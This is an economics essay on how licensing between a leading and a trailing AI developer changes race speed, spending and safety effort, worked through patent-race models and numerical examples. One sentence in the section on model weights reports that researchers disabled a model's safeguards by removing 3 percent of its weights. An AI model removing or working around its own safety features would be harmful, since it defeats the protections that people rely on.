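# How licensing technology from leading to trailing firms affects the AI race

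## Leaders, followers and what a licence transfers

A technology licence lets one party use something that another party owns or knows, usually for payment. Companies that compete in research often license to each other, including companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). When two developers are racing to build the next system, a licence from the one in front (the leader) helps the one behind (the follower). That help can change how hard each of them works from then on, which could speed up or slow down the race.

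In formal models, sharing knowledge can make competitors work harder or slow them down. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, modelled two firms racing for a patent. Both work harder once the leader has shared a single early finding, after which they race separately for the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled AI companies that publish all their findings immediately. None of these companies can get ahead, and they slow down. Much therefore depends on what the follower receives and what it can still win through its own research afterwards.

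### What changes hands

The gap between leader and follower in AI can be short. The research institute Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models about four months behind closed ones, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported in October 2026. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, so "leader" and "follower" describe positions at a given moment, which two companies can swap.

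The most limited kind of transfer is usage access, in which the follower may run the leader's model, typically through an online interface, but never receives a copy of it. The follower can build products on the model or use it as a research tool, while the leader can monitor or close the account. Usage access can still transfer some of the model's capabilities. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes distillation, in which outsiders send a model many queries and train their own model on the answers. Stanford researchers built a compact model called Alpaca this way, by training Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model.

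Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A follower that has the weights can run the model on its own machines and alter it, so the leader can no longer control in practice how the model is used or changed. The leader also loses control over the model's safety features. Henderson and Lemley cite work in which researchers disabled a model's safeguards by removing 3 percent of its weights.

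Weights and usage access both give the follower finished technology that it can use or sell. A leader can also transfer research, in the form of intermediate results or know-how. An intermediate result is a finding that has no market value of its own but that a firm needs before it can begin the next step. Receiving one lets the follower skip a step. Know-how (methods, code, experience) does not complete any steps for the follower, but it makes the follower's own research cheaper or faster.

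Developers guard know-how closely. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent research organisation, examined why Anthropic's Claude models were improving faster than before. Anthropic had the details redacted from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked providing "a roadmap for others to go faster".

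The leader can charge a fixed fee or a royalty, which is a payment on each sale or use. It can also exchange its technology for the follower's technology, for shares or computing power, or for a promise about the follower's conduct, or it can release the technology free to everyone. Gan's slowdown occurs in an ideal version of free release, in which each company's research moves every company forward together. No company gains a head start, and each bears all the danger its research adds. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come with a lag, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the findings too. A leader that releases last year's model but keeps this year's research private is far from the ideal.

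### Secrets and contracts instead of patents

Much of the economic theory of licensing assumes that the leader holds a patent, but AI developers rely more on secrecy. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, explains why in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025). Algorithms, training data and weights are easy to keep secret, while patenting can disclose an invention to rivals after as little as 18 months. US patent examiners may also reject AI methods as abstract ideas, and a company that did get a patent would struggle to detect infringement.

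Patents still play some part. Private Law Theory's *OpenAI’s granted large language model (LLM) patents* counts eleven OpenAI patents and applications that became public in 2024. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't bring claims against it or harm it or its users. OpenAI keeps most of its protection against competitors because, as Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, it can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

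The value of those other rights is less clear. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a model's outputs. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably covers neither weights nor outputs, and that the terms bind only those who accepted them. If a customer posts outputs online, a competitor can train on them without having accepted the terms.

Trade secret law may not fill this gap. A legal analysis on Mondaq finds that weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but that it is harder to determine whether outputs do. According to a Rutgers Law summary, Hrdy argues that federal law allows anyone to reverse engineer a publicly distributed model, even if the terms of use forbid it. Courts may disagree. Hrdy (2025) acknowledges in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* that some have treated a knowing breach of such terms as an improper way to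 acquire a secret.

These differences affect how far a patent model carries over to AI:

- A patent stops the loser from using the invention even if the loser reaches it independently a day later. Trade secret law does not, so the second AI company to arrive still earns something, and the winner's prize is closer to a head start than to a monopoly.
- A patent licence gives permission to use something that is already public. A licence for weights or know-how hands over the information itself, and the follower cannot unlearn it when the contract ends.
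- Grossman and Shapiro assume that each firm sees at once when its rival completes a step. AI companies keep strong models unreleased for months, so a follower may not know how far behind it is.

The last point is a weakness, as Grossman and Shapiro acknowledge. They leave the case of delayed information for other work because firms would then have to keep revising their beliefs about each other.

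### The patent race and the effort rule

In the basic patent race, two firms compete for a prize W, which goes to the first to finish. Each firm chooses a speed p, the probability per unit of time that it completes its current research step. At p = 2, a firm working alone would take half a unit of time on average to complete the step. Speed costs c(p) per unit of time, and each further increase costs more than the one before because promising ideas and talented researchers are scarce. Both firms discount future money at a rate r.

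AI development may have no finishing line of this sort. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that it may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep running to stay ahead of each other. According to Yeni Şafak's report on Anthropic's share prospectus, more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which fits that picture. For AI, then, it is safest to read W as the value of the next lead, however long that lasts.

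Now let V be what a firm expects to earn, after costs and discounting, if it carries on racing, and let q be its rival's speed. Over a short stretch of time three things can happen to the firm. It pays for its research. With a probability proportional to p it wins, and its value jumps from V to W. With a probability proportional to q the rival wins, and its value drops from V to nothing. For V to be a correct valuation, these must add up to a return of r on V:

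rV = −c(p) + p(W − V) − qV

Solving for V gives

V = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

The firm picks the p that makes V as large as possible. A little more speed costs c′(p), the marginal cost of speed, and buys a little more chance of gaining W − V. As long as the gain exceeds the marginal cost, going faster pays. The firm therefore stops where

c′(p) = W − V

At an earlier step of a longer race the reward for success is a better position and not yet the prize, but the same reasoning holds. The general rule is:

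marginal cost of speed = value after success − value now

A firm speeds up whenever its present position gets worse and the reward for success stays the same. A faster rival has this effect because it lowers V, which widens the gap between V and W. Each firm in the basic race therefore speeds up when the other does.

The running example uses c(p) = p², W = 10 and r = 1. The unit of time is arbitrary; if it is ten years, r = 1 means a discount rate of about 10 percent a year. The marginal cost of speed is 2p, so the rule becomes 2p = 10 − V. A firm with no rival and one step to go chooses p = 2.32, and its position is worth 5.37. If a second firm is also one step from the prize, each chooses p = 3.59, and each position is worth only 2.81. The example leaves out the fixed cost of staying in the race that Grossman and Shapiro include. Without that cost, a follower never gains by dropping out,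 so the example cannot show a licence keeping a firm in the race when it would otherwise have quit.

A licence can change any term in the rule for the follower's speed. Know-how lowers the cost of speed, so the follower goes faster. An intermediate result moves the follower to a later step, which changes both the value of success and the value of its present position. Finished technology that earns the follower money while it continues its own research raises the value of its present position. This reduces the gain from success, so the follower slows down. The slowdown disappears if the follower would keep the same income after succeeding, because both values then rise by the same amount.

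The form of payment also affects how fast the follower innovates. A fixed fee that the follower has already paid doesn't change what it gains by innovating, so it doesn't affect its speed. A royalty on the follower's later inventions reduces that gain and slows the follower down. A grant-back clause, which gives the leader rights to the follower's improvements, has the same effect if sharing those improvements reduces what the follower earns from them.

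### Speed, spending and safety

"Race intensity" can mean how fast developers move, how much they spend, or how much safety work they skip. A licence can increase one of these while reducing another, though people often treat them as one thing.

Know-how that lowers a firm's costs can make the race more intense as measured by speed but less intense as measured by total spending. In the running example, the arrival of a rival raises a firm's speed from 2.32 to 3.59 and its spending from 5.37 to 12.92 per unit of time. If the firm instead has no rival but obtains know-how that halves the cost of any given speed, it chooses almost the same speed, 3.58, but spends only 6.42 per unit of time. Because it also expects to finish sooner, its expected total spending, ignoring discounting, falls from 2.32 without the know-how to 1.79 with it.

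Real data show a similar pattern. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. Another reason total spending is a poor guide is that it includes the computing that serves customers. Epoch AI separates computing for research and development from other computing in its breakdown of company budgets.

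Safety effort is harder to infer from either number. Safety work competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, as Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus. In one sample week in July 2026, the company gave safety 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company could double that share without changing its total spending. Askell and colleagues give the usual reason to expect speed and safety to conflict, which is that careful development takes time and money, and a company loses more from delay when being first is worth more.

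A faster race can also be a safer one in Gan's model, where each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Three racing companies that put 5 percent into safety put 50 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When all three must put 25 percent into safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent and race faster, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The model also assumes that serving customers earns the companies nothing, which inflates the speed-up because they can move all of that computing power into research. A company that relied on customer fees would have to take more of the extra safety work out of its capability research.

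## Licensing a research result while the race is still on

Grossman and Shapiro built their model around a race in which the leader has an intermediate result and the follower is still looking for it. The race has two equally difficult steps, which they think of as research and development. The first step yields the intermediate result, and the first firm to complete both steps takes the prize W. If the leader licenses the intermediate result, the follower skips the rest of the first step, and both firms are one step from the prize. The effect of the licence is therefore the difference between this race and one in which the leader is ahead.

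### What each position is worth

Let V₁₀ be the value of being the leader, V₀₁ the value of being the follower, and V₁₁ the value to each firm when both are on the last step. The speeds p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ use the same subscripts. Grossman and Shapiro solve the race backwards. When both firms are on the last step, they are in the basic patent race, so

V₁₁ = (p₁₁W − c(p₁₁)) / (r + 2p₁₁)

When one firm is ahead, the leader pays for its research and may win the prize. The follower may also catch up, in which case the leader's value changes from V₁₀ to V₁₁:

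rV₁₀ = −c(p₁₀) + p₁₀(W − V₁₀) + p₀₁(V₁₁ − V₁₀)

The follower cannot win immediately. If it completes its step it draws level, and if the leader finishes first it gets nothing:

rV₀₁ = −c(p₀₁) + p₀₁(V₁₁ − V₀₁) − p₁₀V₀₁

The effort rule determines the leader's speed through c′(p₁₀) = W − V₁₀ and the follower's through c′(p₀₁) = V₁₁ − V₀₁. The same rule applies at the start, when both firms are on the first step, except that a firm's own success brings it V₁₀ and its rival's success leaves it with V₀₁.

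Solving these equations for the running example (W = 10, r = 1, c(p) = p²) gives the following figures. They illustrate the model and are not estimates for any industry.

| Position | Speed | Value | Combined spending per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the first step | 1.70 each | 1.32 each | 5.75 |
| One firm ahead | leader 2.65, follower 1.21 | leader 4.71, follower 0.40 | 8.45 |
| Both on the last step | 3.59 each | 2.81 each | 25.84 |

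In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the firm that pulled ahead sped up and its rival slowed down, and if the rival then caught up, both went much faster than before. No firm sped up after falling behind in any of the simulations, although they constructed a special case in which one would.

### Why level firms run hardest

Part of the pattern holds for any cost function in which each increase in speed costs more than the one before. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader is always faster than the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level.

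When the follower catches up, the leader's position gets worse (V₁₁ is below V₁₀), so by the effort rule the leader speeds up. If being caught did not worsen its position, a faster follower would do it no harm, and while ahead it would go no faster than a firm with no rival. But a firm on the last step with a level rival always goes faster than a firm alone, as in the basic race. The leader would therefore speed up on being caught, which by the effort rule can happen only if its position got worse, contradicting the assumption.

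To show that the leader is faster than the follower, they compare what each gains from its next success. After substituting the value equations, the leader gains more exactly when

r(W − V₁₁) + p₀₁(W − 2V₁₁) + (p₀₁ − p₁₀)V₁₁ − [c(p₀₁) − c(p₁₀)] > 0

The first two terms are positive, since two level firms cannot together expect to earn more than one prize. Suppose the follower were at least as fast as the leader. The bracket is the extra cost of the follower's higher speed, and it is at most (p₀₁ − p₁₀) times the follower's marginal cost. By the effort rule, that marginal cost is V₁₁ − V₀₁, which is less than V₁₁. The third term is therefore at least as large as the bracket, and the whole expression is positive. This means the leader has more to gain and would choose the higher speed, which contradicts the assumption, so the leader must be the faster firm. It also spends more, because both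 firms face the same costs.

Laboratory experiments give this ordering mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 paid participants, who chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Level players averaged between 1.65 and 1.76, leaders between 1.47 and 1.54, and followers between 0.84 and 0.96. But effort always produced progress in their game, whereas in Grossman and Shapiro's model the time at which a firm completes a step depends on chance. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) reports an experiment that did include chance. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicts.

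In Kassab and Xie's game, some knowledge also leaked between players. Players' effort was about 0.8 points higher after a round with a leak, for the same gap between them. But knowledge leaked only when both players had just invested, and people who invest in one round may be more likely to invest in the next, so the extra effort may not have come from receiving a rival's knowledge.

### What the licence changes

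In the running example, a licence raises the follower's speed from 1.21 to 3.59 and the leader's from 2.65 to 3.59. Their combined spending rises from about 8.5 to 25.8 per unit of time. The expected time to finish falls from about 0.30 to 0.14, or from about three years to seventeen months if the unit is ten years.

The licence makes the race much more intense, measured by speed or by spending per year. Total spending rises only slightly, because the race ends sooner. Ignoring discounting, the firms' expected total spending is 3.32 without the licence and 3.59 with it.

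The leader gives up a good position. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 84 percent to 50 percent, and its value drops from 4.71 to 2.81, so it will not accept a fee below about 1.90. The follower's value rises from 0.40 to 2.81, so it will pay up to about 2.41. Any fee in between leaves both better off. Together they are worth 5.62 with the licence and 5.11 without it, which meets the joint profit condition:

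2V₁₁ > V₁₀ + V₀₁

Licensing increases competition, but it leaves the pair better off overall because they get the prize earlier. After discounting, the prize is worth 8.78 to the pair with the licence and 7.64 without it. Discounted spending rises by less, from 2.53 to 3.16.

If the leader could buy the follower's laboratory and run both, the two firms in the example would together be worth 6.42, because neither laboratory would have to race the other. Grossman and Shapiro note that such a purchase would always be worth more to the firms than a licence, and they rule it out by assumption. They also consider a patent on the intermediate result, which would force the follower out. The leader alone would then be worth 5.37 in the example, which is more than the two firms together are worth without a licence but less than with one.

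### When the firms agree to it

If the firms don't discount the future (r = 0), they won't make the deal in the example, because the pair is worth 7.03 without a licence and 6.67 with one. Finishing early then has no value, so only total spending matters, and the licence increases it. The deal benefits the pair only if r is above about 0.26, or roughly 2.6 percent a year if the unit of time is ten years.

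A larger prize has the same effect as more patience because, with this cost function, whether a deal exists depends only on the ratio of r to W. If r stays at 1 and the prize rises from 10 to 40, the licence slightly reduces the pair's joint value, from 25.47 to 25.42. The larger prize makes level firms compete so hard that they spend more than they gain by finishing early.

Grossman and Shapiro simulated a much wider range of cases, using the cost function c(p) = f + pᵉ, where f is a fixed cost of staying in the race and e measures how steeply the cost of speed rises. They varied W from 20 to 500, f from 10 to 200, r from 0 to 100 and e from 1.5 to 8. (The running example has a smaller prize and no fixed cost, so it lies outside these ranges.) Where the follower would have stayed in the race anyway, a high discount rate, a small prize and a steeply rising cost of speed favoured licensing.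 Steep costs help because they limit how far level firms can push each other. These results were consistent across the simulations, but Grossman and Shapiro could not prove them in general.

For licences alone, the simulations are a better guide than the paper's conclusion, which covers licences, intermediate patents and joint research together. The conclusion is that cooperation is most likely to be worthwhile when competition would otherwise be intense, and that competition is most intense when the prize is large and the cost of speed rises slowly. In the simulations, licensing is more likely to be worthwhile when the prize is smaller and the cost of speed rises faster. The running example shows the same effect for the prize.

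The prize for the next lead in AI may be very large, which would make a leader and follower less likely to agree on a licence for unfinished research. They are more likely to agree if they are impatient (a higher r). Anything that makes a late success worth less than an early one has the same effect, such as a market in which models become outdated within months.

### A follower that would have quit

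So far, the follower has kept racing whether or not it gets a licence. If research has a fixed cost, it may give up. Completing the first step is worth V₁₁ to the follower, so research is worthwhile only if p × V₁₁ exceeds c(p) at some speed p. The follower quits if V₁₁ is below its lowest possible cost per unit of speed, which is the minimum of c(p)/p.

With a fixed cost of 3 added to the running example, a firm pays at least 3.46 per unit of speed. Catching up with the leader is worth only 2.39, so the follower quits. The leader continues alone at a speed of 2.74, and its position is worth 4.52. If it licenses the intermediate result instead, both firms race at a speed of 3.81, and their positions are together worth 4.78. A fee between about 2.13 and 2.39 leaves both firms better off.

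The licence creates a race, which raises combined spending from 10.5 to 35.0 per unit of time and cuts the expected time to finish from 0.36 to 0.13. Part of the fixed cost of the second laboratory is wasted, since only one firm can win. But running two laboratories is a cheaper way to reach a high combined speed than pushing one to its limit. At r = 0 there is no hurry, so one laboratory working at its cheapest speed is the better plan, and the leader does not license its result.

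In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, a follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were large, the prize was small, costs rose steeply with speed or the discount rate was high. Steeply rising costs and a high discount rate also made it profitable to license a follower that would otherwise have left, so leaders have a reason to bring some rivals back into the race.

How far behind a firm must be before it quits depends on the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, firms compete vigorously while they are nearly even, but once one is far enough ahead, the others drop out. A licence that closes a gap that large adds a competitor, which may change the race more than speeding up an existing one.

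### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

Firms can also agree, before either has found the intermediate result, to share it. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a research joint venture, the firms plan their first-step research together, share the result, and then race separately for the prize. As with a licence, both firms are on the last step as soon as either succeeds. Unlike a licence, the venture also lets them coordinate their spending on the first step.

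In the running example, without a fixed cost, each of the venture's two laboratories works on the first step at a speed of 1.25, compared with 1.70 if the firms race from the start and never license. With the venture, the two firms are together worth 3.12 at the outset instead of 2.64. The first step takes longer (0.40 instead of 0.29), but the whole programme finishes sooner (0.54 instead of 0.60) because the firms are always level when they race to complete the last step.

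Grossman and Shapiro conclude that whenever two firms would agree to a licence, they would do better with a joint venture. But a joint venture guarantees intense competition on the last step. In some simulations with large fixed costs or small prizes, the firms did better by racing from the start than by forming a venture, because the loser of the first step would quit.

Joint ventures are hard to time because they appeal mainly to firms that are level. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, finds that firms starting level cooperate at first, but break off in the last stage if they expect to be serious competitors in the market afterwards. A leader more than one step ahead never joins. Firms that do cooperate progress slowly. Results from 86 experimental races supported these conclusions, though the pattern was less clear than in the theory. A licence with a fee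 may therefore be the only form of sharing a leader will consider once a gap has opened.

Joint research can also change which ideas firms try. In Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler's *Research Joint Ventures* (2024), only one of many approaches works, and two separate firms partly duplicate each other's attempts. A venture can divide the approaches between them and spend some of the savings on approaches that neither would have tried. This can raise the chance of success while reducing total spending, particularly when outside finance is expensive. If the firms compete closely in the market and can borrow cheaply, the venture lowers the chance of success, because neither firm can use the innovation to get ahead of the other.

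There is some evidence that Sematech, a research consortium that US chipmakers formed in 1987, saved its members money on research. *SEMATECH Revisited* describes a study by Irwin and Klenow of chip companies' research spending from 1971 to 1993. Membership was associated with slightly lower research spending relative to sales, though the effect was only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow took this to mean that members had stopped paying separately for the same research. We can't tell from spending figures alone whether the research went any faster.

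### More rivals and a second prize

Grossman and Shapiro's race has only two firms, so the firms that sign the licence bear all the extra competition it causes. A third firm would bear part of it. Suppose that in the running example a third firm is already on the last step alongside the leader. If the leader licenses the follower, the combined value of the leader and follower rises from 2.79 to 3.64, a gain of 0.85, compared with about 0.5 in the two-firm race. The third firm's value drops from 2.70 to 1.82.

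The deal also no longer depends on impatience. At r = 0, it raises the pair's value from 3.26 to 4.00, although the three firms together lose. The third firm could also sell the follower the same result, and then the original leader would face the extra competition without receiving a fee. Each of the two front runners therefore has a reason to sell first. With several AI developers close to the front, this may be a stronger motive for licensing than any in the two-firm model.

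The race in the two-firm example also has only one winner, and the loser receives nothing. If the loser receives 2 instead, level firms race at 3.08 rather than 3.59, and the licence becomes more attractive, adding about 0.9 to the pair's joint value. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, likewise finds that research effort falls as the loser's payoff approaches the winner's. In the extreme case where the loser can copy the winner immediately and at no cost, each firm prefers to wait for the other to do the work.

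### Different skills and accumulated knowledge

Whether firms license an intermediate result can depend on whether the steps are equally difficult and the firms equally skilled. Fershtman and Markovich (2009) simulated a six-step race in *Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race*. Equally able firms never licensed an intermediate result, but firms often did when one was better at the early steps and the other at the late ones.

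The values of the different positions help explain this. In one of the paper's examples, each firm pays twice as much for research on the three steps it is worse at. Suppose the firm with the late-step advantage has completed five steps and its rival four. Without licensing, their positions are worth 248.3 in total. Licensing would bring the rival level and reduce the total to 218.1, so the leader keeps its result. If the other firm leads by five steps to four, the total is 217.0, so licensing is just worthwhile because it raises the total to 218.1.

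With a larger difference in skill, a licence can end the race. When each firm pays five times as much on its weak steps, the late-step specialist doesn't take part without licensing, and its rival needs an average of 34 quarters to finish alone. With licensing, the early-step specialist completes three steps, sells the result and leaves, and the other firm finishes the work. The whole process takes only about 17 quarters, even though the firms no longer compete, and total research investment falls from 109.8 to 71.4.

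These firms have complementary skills, unlike an AI leader and a follower that does the same work later. Fershtman and Markovich's negative result for equally able firms does not hold generally, because such firms do license in parts of the range Grossman and Shapiro consider. The result still shows how easily the gains from a deal disappear when two firms differ only in that one is ahead.

Grossman and Shapiro also treat each step as all or nothing, so a firm that has worked on a step for years without completing it is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's knowledge builds up continuously and raises its chance of success later. A firm with more knowledge can spend less on new research, and under most of the assumptions he examines about costs and the chance of success, the follower spends more than the leader. In those cases, for a given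 amount of combined knowledge, the two firms spend the most in total when their knowledge is unequal.

A transfer speeds the follower up if it contains an intermediate result that makes the next step possible, but it may let the follower spend less on research if it only adds to a stock of experience. The exception in Doraszelski's model is research in which knowledge has increasing returns, where a follower that knows little spends more as it learns and only later starts to cut its spending. His result is no reason to expect that sharing AI know-how would slow a follower down, because AI know-how can also make each experiment cheaper, which the knowledge stock in his model does not.

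### When progress is secret

The firms in Grossman and Shapiro's model can always see who is ahead, so the leader reveals nothing new by offering a licence. If progress is secret, offering a licence reveals that the firm has made some. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms can develop a product slowly with existing technology or first look for a faster technology. When discoveries are visible and patentable, the first firm to find the faster technology always patents it and licenses it to the other, but it may prefer to keep the discovery secret when discoveries are hidden.

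The leader does better by keeping its discovery secret because an uninformed rival may keep searching for it. Once the rival learns of the discovery, it can stop searching and put all its resources into the old technology. That gives it a better alternative to paying for a licence, so the fee the leader can charge no longer makes up for the advantage it loses by revealing the discovery.

Kim and Poggi find that firms prefer secrecy to licensing when the prize is large and independent discoverers have strong rights to use what they found. Suppose that, on average, a firm needs a year to develop the product with the old technology, five months to find the new technology, and three more months to develop the product with it. Suppose also that an independent discoverer always keeps the right to use the new technology. By their formula, firms then stop reliably disclosing and licensing it once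 the prize exceeds about twelve times the cost of developing the product with the old technology.

AI development resembles this case because the prize is large and trade secret law doesn't stop a company from using what it discovers independently. But if the rival's best plan is to search for the new technology whether or not the leader has found it, the leader loses nothing by revealing its discovery and has no motive for secrecy.

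Secrecy may also depend on how long the race has lasted. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that can hide an intermediate success, and after a certain time none of them discloses one. The paper also discusses an earlier model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first step is, and one firm's success always helps its rival by showing that the step is easier than feared. An AI leader that offers to license a method likewise reveals that the method works, and the follower keeps that information even if it turns the licence down.

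## Licensing a finished technology to a follower

A follower that receives a finished technology can earn money from it immediately, whereas one that receives an intermediate result has nothing to sell until it completes the next step. Anything the follower invents later will partly replace the income from the finished technology, so it gains less from inventing. Economists call this the replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that an established firm gains less from an invention than an outsider does, because the outsider has no existing profits to lose.

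Suppose that research yields a new production process whose cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If a firm's present process costs 8 per unit, four out of five possible results would be cheaper, and research would save the firm 3.2 per unit on average. If the firm first halves its cost to 4 by licensing a better process, only two out of five results would be cheaper, and the average saving from research would fall by three quarters, to 0.8 per unit.

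### Licensing to stop a rival's search

*Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) uses this effect to explain why a firm would license a competitor. An incumbent has a patented technology, and a potential entrant could do research to find a better one. According to the summary in *Horizontal Licensing* (Hasson, 2004), the incumbent offers the entrant a licence before that research begins, to dissuade it from searching. The incumbent has to share its market but no longer risks losing it to a better technology.

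Suppose the incumbent's market is worth 10, and the entrant can spend 2 on a project with a 30 percent chance of producing a better product. That product would be worth 12 and would wipe out the incumbent's business. Without a licence, the entrant expects to earn 1.6 (30 percent of 12, minus 2), so it goes ahead. The incumbent expects 7 (70 percent of 10), so together they expect 8.6.

With a licence, both firms sell the existing product. Competition reduces the market's value from 10 to 9.5, of which the entrant earns 5.4 before paying for the licence. A better product would now add only 6.6 to its earnings. A 30 percent chance of 6.6 is worth 1.98, just less than the project costs, so the entrant drops the project. The incumbent earns 4.1 from its own sales and needs a fee of at least 2.9 to be as well off as before, and the entrant will pay up to 3.8.

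These figures hold only if the fee is fixed. A royalty on each sale would reduce what the entrant earns from the licensed product, making a product of its own more attractive again.

Together, the two firms gain 0.9 from the deal because most of what the entrant hopes to win already belongs to the incumbent. The entrant's project costs 2 but raises the value of the market by only 0.6 on average, so cancelling it saves the firms a net 1.4, while sharing the market costs them 0.5. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) describes eliminating inefficient research spending as one of two reasons to license; the other is replacing inefficient production methods. Research that is inefficient for the two firms may still benefit their customers, who in this example lose the chance of a better product.

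The firms won't make this deal if the invention is valuable enough. If the better product were worth 25, they would together expect 12.5 without a licence, which is more than the 9.5 they could share with one. This seriously limits the deal's use in AI, because a leader whose current models are worth much less than the next generation can't offer a capable follower enough to make it stop.

The timing of the license also matters, because an entrant that has already found its own technology has no search to give up. Hasson reports that in 1985 Carl Shapiro confirmed Gallini's finding for two firms that already compete, which is closer to the position of most AI developers.

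Gallini and Winter find that in a market with two firms, the possibility of licensing encourages research if the firms' production costs start out close together and discourages it if they are far apart. The replacement effect explains part of this. In the production example, if a firm with a cost of 5 licenses the process costing 4, this lowers its expected research saving from 1.25 to 0.8, a much smaller drop than for the firm that starts at 8. The hope of selling a licence later also affects research in their model, and can encourage it. If AI followers are only about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates for freely downloadable models, a licence for the leader's current model should reduce their incentive to innovate by relatively little.

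### When there are several followers

Jiang and Shi (2018) point out in *Intercompetitor licensing and product innovation* that Gallini considers only one entrant. If there are several, a leader that has persuaded one to stop its own research may still lose its market to another, and each additional licence divides the market further.

A leader may instead license one firm to hold back another. Hollis (1996), in *Subsidizing the Competition*, describes a model by Katharine Rockett in which an incumbent whose patent is about to expire licenses a weak competitor to keep a stronger one out. Hollis shows that a leader can also benefit from giving technology away to many firms. In his model, followers' costs fall as they gain production experience. When more followers share the market, each produces less and learns less, so its costs stay higher.

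In one of Hollis's simulations, the leader earns 3,334 with three competitors and 6,007 with seven. It could pay each of the seven a subsidy of 80 to enter and still make 5,447. The result depends on how much followers learn from production. In another simulation, with half the rate of learning, the leader's profit falls slightly with each additional competitor.

Hollis suggests that IBM may have had this motive when it published the complete technical specifications of its personal computer in the early 1980s, which drew in many makers of compatible machines. A free release of model weights could have a similar effect if it split customers among many small developers. But Hollis assumes that followers learn nothing from each other's production. AI developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so dividing the market among them would slow their learning less.

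### The leader's own research

Gallini's argument is about the entrant's effort. *License to Be More Innovative* (Lin, 1997) adds the effect on the leader. A patent holder that is profiting well from its current technology has less reason to look for the next one and may lose the next race to a more motivated rival. Licensing the technology gives up the patent holder's lead, which increases its incentive to innovate. Lin calls this the "catching-up" effect and finds that it can make licensing worthwhile even when licensing lowers the two firms' current profits. Licensing also reduces the licensee's incentive to do research, and Lin concludes that it slows innovation overall.

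It isn't obvious why the follower's slowdown should outweigh the leader's speed-up. The patent race from the earlier sections, which is simpler than a full model of a licensing market, suggests one reason. Suppose the leader and the follower each earn an income from current technology until one of them wins the next race. The winner gets W and the loser gets nothing. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the leader's and the follower's positions, and p₁ and p₂ their speeds. With a cost of speed of p², the effort rule gives 2p₁ = W − V₁ for the leader and 2p₂ = W − V₂ for the follower. Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives

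p₁ + p₂ = W − (V₁ + V₂)/2

The firms agree to a licence only if it increases V₁ + V₂, which is the joint profit condition. A fixed fee moves money between the firms, so it doesn't change this sum. But anything that increases V₁ + V₂ reduces the firms' combined speed, so in this race every licence for finished technology that both firms would sign slows innovation.

For example, suppose W = 10, r = 1, and current technology earns the leader 6 per unit of time and the follower 1. The follower races faster, at 3.46 against the leader's 3.19. If a licence lets each firm earn 4, both race at 3.28. The leader speeds up by 0.09 and the follower slows down by 0.18, so their combined speed falls from 6.64 to 6.55. Any fee between about 0.18 and 0.36 makes both firms better off.

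The example also reproduces a weak form of Lin's other finding. If the licence left each firm with an income of 3.5, keeping their combined income at 7, they would still gain very slightly, because two firms spend less to reach a given combined speed when they share the work equally. They would therefore accept a small loss of current income in exchange for the licence.

The slowdown in this example is only about 1 percent, and the rule behind it depends on the cost function. If the cost of speed rises more steeply than p², the leader's extra effort could outweigh the follower's lost effort. The rule also requires that the licence not change the follower's reward for success. A licence for an intermediate result does change it, by bringing the follower within one step of the prize, so it can increase both the firms' joint value and their speed.

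Lin's result concerns a licence signed before the next race begins. Licensing only after a race is over has the opposite effect and always speeds up innovation compared with no licensing, according to *Coordinating R&D race through patent licensing* (Lin, 2005).

### When the licence also helps with research

Choi (1997), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, attributes Gallini's result to the assumption that a firm's current technology doesn't affect its ability to innovate. Choi argues that innovation is cumulative in practice, and that a licensed technology helps a firm develop the next one.

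Choi's own model distinguishes core technology from peripheral technology. The licensee can produce with either, but at lower cost with the core technology. Only a licensee with the core technology can join the race for the next product. If it is then as good at research as the leader, its chance of winning rises from zero to one half. Licensing the core technology therefore adds a competitor in research, unlike the licence in Gallini's model, which removes one.

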